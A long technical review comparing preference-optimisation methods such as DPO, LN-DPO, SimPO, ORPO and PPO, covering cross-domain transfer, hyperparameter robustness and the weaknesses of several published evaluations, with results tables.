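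DPO also widened the untrained Llama model's gap between Reddit posts and news by less than 3 points. It gained 45 points on Reddit posts and 42 on news, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. PPO gained nothing on Reddit posts but 44 points on news, which is hard to explain as transfer of preferences learned on Reddit. Perhaps the untrained model often failed to write a proper news summary, and several kinds of training corrected that.

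The gap is even more misleading in the OLMo results. The judge rated the DPO model about the same as before training in both domains, yet its gap of −1.0 looks excellent. ORPO had the largest gap but by far the best score on news.

Even a gap of zero between win rates on Reddit posts and news articles has no clear meaning, because the human summaries used for comparison also change. On Reddit posts, the model's summaries are compared with those written by Reddit users, and on news articles with highlights from CNN or the Daily Mail. A win rate can fall because the model's summaries are worse or because the human ones are better. Comparing the model's score on the new domain with the untrained model's score there is a better basis for choosing a method.

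### Examples and artificial preferences from the new domain

Developers often have some text from the domain where they will use a model, but no preference data. Karouzos and colleagues tried three ways of using such text. Mixed SFT trains on human-written examples from both domains before preference optimisation on Reddit pairs, and target SFT uses only examples from the new domain at that first stage. Pseudo-labelling replaces the Reddit data with artificial preference pairs for the new domain. These are Llama's win rates on news:

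| Method | Reddit data only | Mixed SFT | Target SFT | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 36.1 | 57.3 | 54.9 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 58.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 51.1 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 35.3 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 82.4 |
| PPO | 59.7 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| GRPO | 58.8 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 80.2 |

Without artificial preferences, DPO after mixed SFT gave the best result. The same was true for OLMo, where this combination scored 66.9% on news and 87.8% on Reddit posts. The 20.9-point gap between these scores was among the largest, so choosing the model with the smallest gap would have ruled out the best one.

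The order of the training stages also affected the scores. With SFT alone, Llama scored 56.4% on news when it was trained on news examples before Reddit examples, but 35.2% when the order was reversed. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit examples between target SFT and DPO raised the news score from 56.8% to 65.6%.

For pseudo-labelling, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote three summaries of each news article. Each of these summaries became the chosen response in a pair, with the original human summary as the rejected one. A tenth of these data worked about as well as the full set, with the DPO score falling from 78.5% to 77.1% and the KTO score rising from 83.0% to 84.4%.

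These gains are less impressive than they look. The pairs train the model to prefer the larger model's style to the human summary, and the test then compares its output with the human summary. GPT-5-nano, which also judged the final models, preferred the larger model's text in 96.5% of 200 sampled news pairs, so the student learned to imitate text that this judge nearly always favours. With Llama, plain SFT on the artificial summaries also scored higher than DPO, so most of the benefit came from the new text and not from the preference loss. Because the model had now trained on news, its score no longer measures how well it handles an unfamiliar domain.

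Pseudo-labelling also made the outputs much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity between them. Diversity was 0.24 for DPO with Reddit data only and 0.07 with pseudo-labels. Some uniformity is harmless in summarisation, since summaries of the same article should agree, but the model also used the same template for unrelated articles about food trends, Greek islands and the rules of football.

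They conclude that online methods preserve diversity better. This holds for pseudo-labelling, where PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. But with Reddit data only, PPO had the lowest diversity of any method (0.21), and KTO (0.41) kept more than either online method.

### Small gaps in question answering

Moving from engineering to cooking questions hardly changed the win rates. For Llama, DPO scored 60.7% on engineering and 61.5% on cooking. This is weak evidence that preferences about helpful answers transfer well between topics, because the untrained model already scored 61.4% on cooking, and none of the methods improved on this by more than a point when they used only engineering data.

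The judge may also have missed real differences. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model explained how they stop fat from running off the pan, smoking and catching fire. An engineer might well answer like that, but a cook would probably talk about flavour and gravy. Under the general instructions used in the main comparison, the judge only had to pick the more helpful response, and it often accepted such answers. Karouzos and colleagues also wrote stricter instructions that ask for ordinary kitchen terms and penalise engineering jargon.

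The human check is inconclusive. The annotators answered the same general question about helpfulness and needed no knowledge of cooking. Their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.22 and 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa between annotators averaged 0.25 on engineering and 0.30 on cooking.

### Safety on new kinds of harm

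In the safety test, an automatic moderation system from OpenAI checked each response, and the score is the share of responses it did not flag. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 35.9% on cybercrime and 48.2% on violence. SFT and preference optimisation on cybercrime data raised the violence score to 61.6% with KTO, but lowered it to 46.6% with GRPO and 41.9% with ORPO. With PPO, the cybercrime score was 12.28 points below the violence score, the same gap as before fine-tuning, which suggests that training had changed little. With DPO, the cybercrime score ranged from 2.9 points below the violence score to 17.1 points above it, depending on which data each stage used.

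The SFT stage sometimes made results worse. Llama scored 70.5% on violence when trained with KTO without SFT, compared with 35.5% when SFT on cybercrime data came first. The SFT examples apparently changed the model in a way that KTO did not reverse.

With pseudo-labels from the violence domain, KTO reached moderation scores of 95.5% for Llama and 95.8% for OLMo. The larger model had instructions to decline dangerous requests while still offering useful alternatives. The moderation score doesn't measure whether a model offers useful alternatives, so a model that refused every request would get 100%.

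### One configuration per method

Karouzos and colleagues list one fixed setting for each method and describe no search, so their tables compare six particular configurations, and a method's poor result may come from its settings. The clearest case is DPO on OLMo, which had no visible effect after SFT on Reddit data but produced one of the strongest models in the study after mixed SFT. Too low a learning rate could explain the lack of effect, but the change after mixed SFT shows that the starting model mattered too. Trying two or three learning rates would help to separate these explanations.

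With Llama, pseudo-labels improved results on news by over 20 points for five of the six methods, so this benefit is unlikely to depend on the exact settings. With Reddit data only, DPO, PPO and GRPO differed by under 2 points, and a small change in any learning rate could reverse these differences. The contrast between online and offline training is also uncertain, because PPO and GRPO are both online but differed by 19 points on news with pseudo-labels.

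A second comparison has a similar weakness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. They used fixed settings for DPO, KTO and ORPO. For PPO they tuned only the KL penalty, because the model began to refuse harmless requests when it moved too far from the reference model. The table shows how often models gave a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, as judged by a larger Llama model. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are safety datasets that the models had not trained on. The paper has no PPO results for Qwen2, the second starting model.

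| Harmful answers (%) | LLaMA, training source | LLaMA, BeaverTails | LLaMA, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, training source | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |

Small differences between methods on familiar prompts became large on new ones. The DPO and KTO versions of LLaMA were within 3 points of each other on prompts from the training source but 32 points apart on DataAdvisor.

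The ranking did not hold for the second model, however. DPO was much safer than KTO with LLaMA but much less safe with Qwen2. Janiak and colleagues recommend DPO and PPO for safety, but their results support the advice on DPO for only one of their two models. ORPO was more consistent, ranking least safe in every column, though it too was tested in only one configuration.

The other main finding, that DPO and KTO give the most factual answers on new prompts, depends on the test set. On AlpacaEval's prompts, at a low sampling temperature, ORPO's answers were at least as factual as the reference answers 64.2% of the time and DPO's 63.4%. The gap between familiar and new prompts was still larger for ORPO, because it scored higher on the familiar ones. DPO and KTO had a clear lead only on a set of harder, multi-step instructions, where they scored 82.7% and 83.9%, compared with 77.1% for ORPO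 and 74.5% for PPO. The judge's definition of factuality included completeness, which may have favoured long answers, and DPO's answers were the least concise on that set.

Neither comparison includes SimPO or LN-DPO, and neither varies the settings of an offline method. They show that results on new prompts can differ greatly between training runs, but not how much of the difference comes from the method. Measuring that requires training models with many configurations and testing them on another dataset. Ahrabian and colleagues did this by training on SafeRLHF and testing on HH-RLHF.

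## The experiment that measured hyperparameter robustness on out-of-distribution prompts

Ahrabian and colleagues posted this study in July 2024 as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO* and published it in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They wanted to know which of DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO is most likely to give a good model to someone who can't run a large hyperparameter search. Their answer changed slightly between the two versions. They wrote in the first that SimPO and LN-DPO beat DPO even when each method has its best settings, and in the abstract of the second that the three perform similarly at their best settings but differ at other settings.

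### Training on SafeRLHF and testing on HH-RLHF

The training data came from SafeRLHF, a set of over 30,000 expert comparisons. Each entry has a prompt, two responses, and labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe or unsafe. Following Xu and colleagues, Ahrabian and colleagues dropped every pair whose responses were both safe or both unsafe. In each remaining pair, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe.

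This filter can make a model less helpful. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO, removing the pairs with two unsafe responses raised the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 80.8% and improved helpfulness too. Also removing the pairs with two safe responses, the only pairs in which the label depended on helpfulness, raised the share to 95.8% but lowered the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86.

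The test prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels are human preferences, as Xu and colleagues say, although Ahrabian and colleagues describe the change of dataset as a move from human labels to labels by language models. The datasets differ more in aim than in labelling. The training pairs reward only safety, while HH-RLHF also covers helpfulness. A model could therefore lose points by learning its training data too well, for instance by refusing harmless requests.

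Every preference run started from the same SFT checkpoint of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. To get this checkpoint, Ahrabian and colleagues tried four learning rates (1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵) with one and three epochs, and kept the model that scored best on the test set. They used the same eight combinations for preference optimisation, with batches of 256 pairs. Crossing them with the coefficients in each loss gives these grids:

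| Method | β | γ | Coefficient combinations | Runs in the full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | – | 5 | 40 |
| LN-DPO | 1.0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5 | – | 6 | 48 |
| SimPO | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 24 | 192 |

Each trained model answered the test prompts in at most 256 tokens. OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023), a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, scored the responses. The metrics were the average score, the win rates against the dataset's chosen responses and against the SFT model, response length, and KL divergence from the SFT model.

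### Small differences at the best settings

The table gives results for each method's best configuration. The changes are relative to DPO, so "+2.7%" on a DPO score of 1.6 means a score of about 1.64.

| Metric | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Win rate against chosen responses | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |
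| Mean length in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| KL divergence per token | 0.5 | −17.7% | −3.6% |

The three methods produce answers of similar quality, with LN-DPO and DPO nearly tied. They differ more clearly in answer length, which is about 92 tokens for SimPO, 101 for LN-DPO and 120 for DPO.

SimPO's lower KL divergence is mostly due to these shorter answers, because the KL figure is a sum over tokens. Per token, the best SimPO model had moved almost as far from the SFT model as the best DPO model. LN-DPO stayed closer to the SFT model on both measures.

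### Larger differences away from the best settings

Over the whole grid, SimPO and LN-DPO had higher average scores than DPO, and a relatively large share of DPO runs scored below the SFT model they started from. Because a few answers with very high rewards can raise an average, Ahrabian and colleagues also compared models prompt by prompt, using each method's best configuration and the one at the 75th percentile. The two win rates in each cell don't add up to 100, presumably because of ties.

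| Comparison | Best configurations (%) | 75th-percentile configurations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 51.1 to 47.5 | 54.3 to 44.3 |
| LN-DPO against DPO | 49.5 to 49.0 | 51.8 to 45.7 |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | 51.1 to 46.4 | 50.1 to 47.3 |

As the hyperparameter settings get worse, SimPO's lead over DPO grows from under 4 points to 10, and LN-DPO goes from a tie with DPO to a 6-point lead. This is the main evidence that DPO is less robust than the other two methods. SimPO's lead over LN-DPO shrinks from almost 5 points to 3, so there is no sign that SimPO is more robust than LN-DPO.

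At the very top of each method's ranking, DPO had the highest KL divergence from the SFT model, but among the top 10% it had the lowest. Ahrabian and colleagues think this low divergence is a sign that many DPO runs failed to learn anything beyond the SFT model, rather than an advantage. The top 10% of 40 runs is only four models, so if some of those had hardly changed, good DPO runs were rare.

The advantage in length over DPO also shrank. Among each method's best models, SimPO and LN-DPO both wrote shorter answers than DPO. In the top quarter, SimPO's answers were still the shortest overall, but LN-DPO produced more of the very long answers than DPO did. The real differences may have been larger, because the 256-token limit cuts off the longest answers.

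### The advice for each setting

For DPO, lower values of β gave better but more variable results, and Ahrabian and colleagues consider 0.05 the best compromise. The higher variance is expected, since a low β combined with a high learning rate can move the model much too far from the reference model. The grid included learning rates up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times DPO's original default.

For LN-DPO, most of the best models had β between 1.0 and 2.0, and results varied less than with DPO. SimPO also did better on average at lower β, and its best models had γ between 1.0 and 1.4.

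They recommend starting with SimPO, with β at 1.0 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2, because it tolerates poor settings and keeps answers short. They also report that SimPO trained in almost half the time DPO took, a much larger reduction than the 20% that Meng and colleagues measured. If two SimPO runs take as long as one DPO run, four SimPO runs would fit in the time needed for two DPO runs, and the chance of trying at least one configuration in the method's top quarter would rise from 44% to 68%.

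They recommend LN-DPO where drift from the starting model could damage other abilities. In their plots, SimPO's answers diverged most per token from that model, even among its best runs, though its average divergence in the table above is slightly lower than DPO's. They didn't test other abilities, and left the choice between SimPO and LN-DPO in such cases to future work.

The recommended β of 1.0 is the lowest value in the SimPO grid, so a lower one might do better. But SimPO collapses with β = 0.1 and three epochs, according to *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). A grid that included that value would have made SimPO look much less robust.

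### How much the grids explain

SimPO's best score benefits more from luck than DPO's because it was chosen from 192 runs rather than 40. If the runs were independent and both methods' scores followed the same normal distribution, SimPO's best would lead by about 0.57 standard deviations on average. Its actual lead in mean score is about 0.043, so the larger search alone would be enough to produce it if the standard deviation between configurations were 0.08. Neighbouring configurations give similar results, which reduces the advantage of running more of them, but the small lead is still poor evidence that SimPO is better.

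The 75th percentile depends on which values a grid contains, though it doesn't rise just because the grid has more points. Here, the difference between the two grids probably hurt DPO. With 100-token responses, LN-DPO's whole range of β corresponds to a DPO β of 0.01 to 0.035. DPO's three highest values of β, used in 24 of its 40 runs, therefore encourage much smaller changes in the log-ratios than any value in the LN-DPO grid. One would expect those runs to stay close to the SFT model.

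Suppose DPO's ten best runs all used β = 0.01 or 0.05. In the full grid, the 75th-percentile configuration is roughly the tenth best of 40. Removing the three highest values of β would leave 16 runs, and the 75th-percentile configuration would be roughly the fourth best, so DPO would look more robust although no model had changed.

Ahrabian and colleagues used coefficient values that were common in earlier papers. For LN-DPO they began with SimPO's range of β and then tried lower values, which gave better results. This is reasonable, but it doesn't make the ranges equivalent. The wide range is realistic for a newcomer, who might well start from DPO's original default of 0.1, in the part of the grid where little happens. But someone who already knows to keep β at 0.05 or below faces an easier search than the 40 runs suggest.

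The difference in ranges can't explain everything, though. DPO's results varied most at its lowest β, where it should behave most like LN-DPO, yet LN-DPO's results varied less. This suggests that length normalisation itself helps, but the evidence is only eight DPO runs at each β, with no repeated seeds. Comparing those eight runs with the LN-DPO runs at β = 1.0 would also be fairer than comparing the whole grids.

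### One model, one scorer and a reused test set

All the results come from one model, one training dataset and one scorer. The scorer dates from April 2023 and was already old when the study appeared. Ahrabian and colleagues say they chose it because it is small and did well on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

The test prompts are probably more familiar to the scorer than to the trained models. OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, a larger model from the same family as the scorer, was trained partly on a tenth of Anthropic's preference data. If the scorer had similar training data, its scores on HH-RLHF should be more reliable than its scores on an entirely new domain. But a single small scorer can have a bias that favours one method, such as giving short answers higher scores, and all three measures of quality would then share that bias.

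The SFT checkpoint was chosen because it scored best of eight on the test set, so its score includes some luck and makes the model look slightly better than it is. This doesn't favour any of the three methods, since they all start from that checkpoint. But some of the DPO runs that ended below the SFT model may have done so by less than the amount its score was inflated.

A more serious problem is that the test scores also determine which configuration counts as best. In practice, developers rarely have scores on the prompts their users will send. They choose settings using data like their training data, and those settings may work badly on other prompts. The best scores in the study are therefore what each method could reach with a perfect choice of settings. The 75th percentile is closer to what a small search would give.

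### Later comparisons

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, contains the closest replication of this experiment. The developers trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with each of the three methods, and evaluated the results by averaging scores over a set of benchmarks instead of using a reward model.

| Method | Configurations tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
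|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| LN-DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Both SimPO runs made the model worse, which goes against the advice to start with SimPO. LN-DPO produced the only models that beat the SFT checkpoint, and the developers adopted it for their final models. That fits the advice to prefer LN-DPO where other abilities matter.

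LN-DPO doesn't look robust in these results, however. Its six runs span more than 10 points and average 54.1, which is below the single DPO run. The developers compared the best of the six with the only DPO configuration they tried, so this comparison has the same flaw as the ones Ahrabian and colleagues criticised. For someone who can do only one or two runs, the *Tulu 3* results are no reason to expect a higher score from LN-DPO than from DPO.

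The worst LN-DPO run used β = 2, which is within the range Ahrabian and colleagues recommend. With the learning rate fixed and three epochs of training, the average rose from 46.8 at β = 2 to 53.4 at β = 5 and 55.2 at β = 10. Response length may explain why this result disagrees with their recommendation. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) point out in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* that UltraFeedback's responses are much longer than SafeRLHF's. A β of 2 with 100-token responses acts like a β of 6 with 300-token ones. At β = 5, training for one epoch instead of three raised the average from 53.4 to 57.3.

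Other searches have settled on very different values of β. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), random search gave β = 1 and γ = 1.0 for SimPO on both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, close to what Ahrabian and colleagues advise, but β = 1 was again the lowest value tried. The best settings in *RainbowPO* (2024) had β = 10 for both SimPO and length-normalised DPO, several times higher than anything in the 2024 grids. The advice on β is probably specific to data like SafeRLHF.

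*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) provides some independent support for SimPO's robustness. It compared several ways of generating training data for mathematics. With data from one of them, DTS, SimPO did well in every configuration tried and consistently beat the other training methods. This stability was clearest with DTS data, so it may be due as much to the data as to SimPO's loss.

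Wu and Echarghaoui write that Ahrabian and colleagues showed LN-DPO to be superior to DPO, and they use the length-normalised loss in all their own experiments without repeating the test. The original results support that claim at the 75th percentile, but the two methods were practically tied at the best settings.

### Separating unfamiliar prompts from sensitive training

Ahrabian and colleagues report no matching results on SafeRLHF's own test prompts, so their study can't show whether DPO's scores vary so much because the prompts are unfamiliar or would vary just as much on familiar ones. Xu and colleagues tested on both datasets, but they trained a separate model for each and used different scorers, so their results don't show which explanation is right either.

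A crossed experiment would. One trains every configuration on SafeRLHF and again on HH-RLHF, then tests every model on both sets of prompts with the same scorer. For each method this gives four standard deviations over its configurations. With invented numbers for DPO, they might be:

| | Tested on SafeRLHF | Tested on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SafeRLHF | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Trained on HH-RLHF | 0.22 | 0.25 |

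The 2024 study covers only the top right cell. Adding the top left one would show the standard deviation rising from 0.17 to 0.30. This rise could come from unfamiliar prompts, or from scores varying more on HH-RLHF whatever the training data. Comparing models on the same test prompts separates the two effects. On both HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, the standard deviation is 0.05 higher for models trained on the other dataset. Unfamiliar prompts therefore account for 0.05 of the 0.13 rise, and the choice of test set accounts for the other 0.08.

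Repeating the calculation for LN-DPO and SimPO would show whether unfamiliar prompts hurt DPO's robustness in particular. If variation increased by a similar amount for all three methods, and DPO already varied more on familiar prompts, its sensitivity would come from training and not from the change of prompts. For a fair test, the ranges of β should correspond to similar changes in the log-ratios, and a few configurations should be run with several seeds to measure how much of the variation is noise. Both datasets also need the same labelling rule, because a change from labelling for safety alone to labelling for safety and helpfulness would otherwise look like an effect of new prompts.

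The most useful part of this experiment also takes the least work. If the 280 trained models still exist, they only need to be run on SafeRLHF's test prompts. One could then pick each method's best configuration on those familiar prompts and look up its score on HH-RLHF. The normalised regret would show whether tuning on data like the training set produces a good model for other prompts. The SafeRLHF scores could also show what happened in the DPO runs that scored below the SFT model. Runs that did well on SafeRLHF had learned safety at the expense of something else, while runs that did badly on both datasets had learned little or had collapsed.

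*TPO* (2026) proposes a version of DPO designed for changes in the data. It tests the same trained models on familiar data and under several kinds of shift, including new prompts and changed preferences. The tests measure how accurately a model ranks two given responses, not how well it writes. On the shifted data, the paper varies only TPO's three robustness coefficients. The one that guards against changed preferences has the most influence. Moderate values help, but values that are too high reduce accuracy. The test does not vary DPO's β or learning rate, so it doesn't show whether their best values differ between familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

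## How the methods compare when each is tuned

Ahrabian and colleagues tested one starting model, and their ranges of β did not give the three methods equal chances. Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared eight methods under more similar conditions, using Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as starting models. For each model, they trained every method from the same SFT checkpoint and tuned it over at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates. These experiments and some further tests on mathematics used about 651 GPU-days.

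After tuning, the methods differed less than the papers introducing them had suggested. The clearest remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Let r_c and r_r be the scores a method gives the chosen and rejected responses. In DPO the score is the log-ratio, and in SimPO it is the average log-probability per token. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference r_c − r_r. A pointwise loss has one term that pushes r_c up and another that pushes r_r down, however large the gap between them is.

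Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected response scores 1. A typical pairwise loss, −log σ(r_c − r_r), is 0.13. A typical pointwise loss, −log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r), is 1.36, mostly because the rejected response still has a positive score. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves the pairwise loss unchanged but cuts the pointwise loss to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore also adjusts the overall level of the scores for a prompt, which doesn't affect which response ranks higher.

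DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, while APO-Zero, NCA and ASFT are pointwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues count Cal-DPO as pointwise because it sets a target for each score, but its loss also includes a pairwise term.

ORPO and ASFT were the odd ones out. Their developers meant them to train a pre-trained model directly, with no separate SFT stage, no reference policy and no β. Both use the log-odds of a response as its score. If p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, then

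r = log( p / (1 − p) )

and the original losses are

ORPO: L = −log p_c − λ log σ( r_c − r_r )

ASFT: L = −log p_c − λ [ log σ( r_c ) + log σ( −r_r ) ]

The first term is an SFT loss on the chosen response, and λ weights the preference term. Because σ(r) equals p, ASFT's preference term is just −log p_c − log(1 − p_r), which already rewards the model for making the chosen response probable. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the SFT term was redundant. They removed it, started both methods from an SFT model, and multiplied the scores by β as in the other methods:

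ORPO with β: L = −log σ( βr_c − βr_r )

ASFT with β: L = −log σ( βr_c ) − log σ( −βr_r )

### What a missing setting can hide

The separate SFT stage alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% in its original form to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO, using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback data. ASFT improved less, from 14.5% to 16.4%. Extra tuning can't explain these gains, because the search for the original forms covered four values of λ, three learning rates and two training lengths, while the search for the new forms covered only three learning rates.

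Adding a tunable β helped ASFT much more than ORPO. When the 3B model summarised Reddit posts, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0, compared with fixing β at 1 and tuning only the learning rate. ASFT reached 87.2%, so it must have scored about 44% at β = 1, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%. For the 8B model trained on UltraFeedback, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 were 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

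The loss shows why β = 1 was a poor choice. Ignoring the leading factor of β, which the Adam optimiser mostly cancels, ASFT pushes down the probability of a rejected response with a weight of about σ(βr_r). At β = 1 this weight equals p_r, so it falls to 0.05 once the response's typical token has a probability of 0.05. At β = 0.001, the best value for ASFT on the summaries, the weight is still about 0.5.

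Leaving β out of a loss amounts to fixing it at 1. Someone who compared the published form of ASFT with a tuned DPO would have concluded that ASFT hardly works, but its poor performance was mostly due to the fixed β. The same could be true of any method promoted as having few hyperparameters.

### Results at the best settings

Summarising Reddit posts was easy. All the methods except ASFT won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons on 500 test posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. DPO scored 91.2%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise method, scored highest. With 500 posts the standard error is about 1.3 points, so this test gives little evidence about which of these seven methods is best.

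The two families' results differed with the 8B model on UltraFeedback. The number of runs in the table is calculated from the lists of β values and learning rates, and excludes a few extra runs at extreme β values.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Family | Runs | AlpacaEval 2, best run | AlpacaEval 2, mean of top three | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
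| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on both benchmarks, with an average lead of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. The hyperparameter search was less equal than described. It covered only one learning rate for SimPO, taken from earlier work, and fixed the ratio of γ to β, while it covered three learning rates for DPO and IPO. But the pointwise methods had more runs in total (112, compared with 67 for the pairwise methods), so the unequal search should have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

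Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the split by dividing the eight methods into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. The actual division gave the largest difference, so p = 1/70 (0.014), the lowest value this test can produce. Results for the 3B model were mixed, with p = 0.057 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.014 on ArenaHard. The methods split as cleanly with Mistral 7B as with the 8B model. On mathematics problems, which need no judge, the two families overlapped for the 7B Qwen2.5 model but separated for the 14B one.

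They attribute this to pointwise losses training the model to fit the general level of the scores as well as the ranking. In their account, a small model on a hard task can't fit the level anyway, and a large model on an easy task has enough capacity for both, so fitting the level takes capacity away from ranking only between these extremes. Tiny networks trained on artificial data showed this pattern when the data gave some prompts higher scores overall, and showed no difference between the families when it did not. However, without an independent measure of how hard each real task was, the explanation could fit many patterns of results.

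None of the methods was clearly better than DPO. At 8B, DPO had the lowest scores of the four pairwise methods on both benchmarks, but it trailed the best by only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8, and by 2.5 points on ArenaHard. At 3B, its AlpacaEval 2 score of 11.4% was the highest of all eight methods.

This difference is much smaller than the one Meng and colleagues found when they introduced SimPO, which beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on ArenaHard. They had tuned their baselines, and wrote that tuning was crucial for every offline method. But with a Mistral 7B model trained on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, IPO scored 11.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in their study and 24.5% in the later one, while SimPO rose only from 21.5% to 23.1%. The setups differ in some details, but IPO's gain of nearly 13 points probably means that it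 was far from its best in the first study.

SimPO scored lowest of the four main pairwise methods in mathematics. It averaged 28.9% against DPO's 30.2% with the smaller Qwen model, and 31.5% against 32.8% with the larger one. Its hyperparameter search was the longest of the four, covering 11 values of β, at least six ratios of γ to β and four learning rates. The best β was 20, the highest value tried, so an even larger one might have narrowed the gap.

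### How quickly the scores fall

Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's top three configurations. At 8B, this average was below the method's best score by 0.7 points for DPO and SimPO, 1.1 for IPO and 2.6 for ORPO. ORPO had the highest peak of the eight methods but the lowest top-three average of the four pairwise methods. Its second and third configurations averaged 24.4%, almost 4 points below its best, so someone with a few runs would be better off with any of the other three pairwise methods.

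However, the top three runs are nearly half of SimPO's seven but only a sixth of DPO's 18. SimPO's top three are close together even though its β values ranged from 0.05 to 5, which is a good sign, but its learning rate was already known to work. At 3B, where SimPO had all four learning rates, it lost slightly more than DPO (0.4 points against 0.3). The check shows that one lucky run didn't decide the ranking of the two families, but it can't show how badly a poor configuration would perform.

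The curves of quality against KL divergence have a similar limitation. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rate against distance from the reference model, using only the best learning rate for each β. The curves therefore show the effect of β when the learning rate is well chosen, but omit the runs that did badly because of a poor learning rate. At 8B, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

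Another plot includes every run in the grid, arranged by the learning rate divided by β. They conclude from it that methods with a reference policy are generally more stable and less likely to lose quality, although their peaks are no higher. That favours DPO over ORPO and ASFT. The implication for SimPO is less clear, because they elsewhere treat it as having a uniform reference policy.

DPO also did better than most methods when the starting model was weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of the UltraChat data, then applied each method with the settings that had worked best after full SFT. With 10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the others, and at 3% even ASFT did better than SimPO and ORPO.

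### The Apertus 1.5 sweeps

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The technical report on version 1.5, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), describes hyperparameter searches for DPO and LN-DPO, starting from the same 8B SFT checkpoint. Each model's score is an average over 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, chat, mathematics, coding, multilingual ability and safety.

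The developers ran plain DPO in 60 configurations, combining five values of β from 0.01 to 1.0, four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ and three batch sizes. The best improved on the SFT model by 4.1 points, and the ten best were within 0.5 points of one another. Those ten include all six runs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.05 or 0.1, so a single run with those settings, at any of the three batch sizes, would have come within 0.5 points of the best result.

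Xu and colleagues conclude that batch size matters little, since all three sizes appear in the top ten. This seems right near the centre of the range of good settings but not at its edges. The runs with the highest learning rate, or with β = 0.01, made the top ten only with the largest batch, which means fewer updates. The report lists only the ten best runs, so the other 50 could have been nearly as good or much worse.

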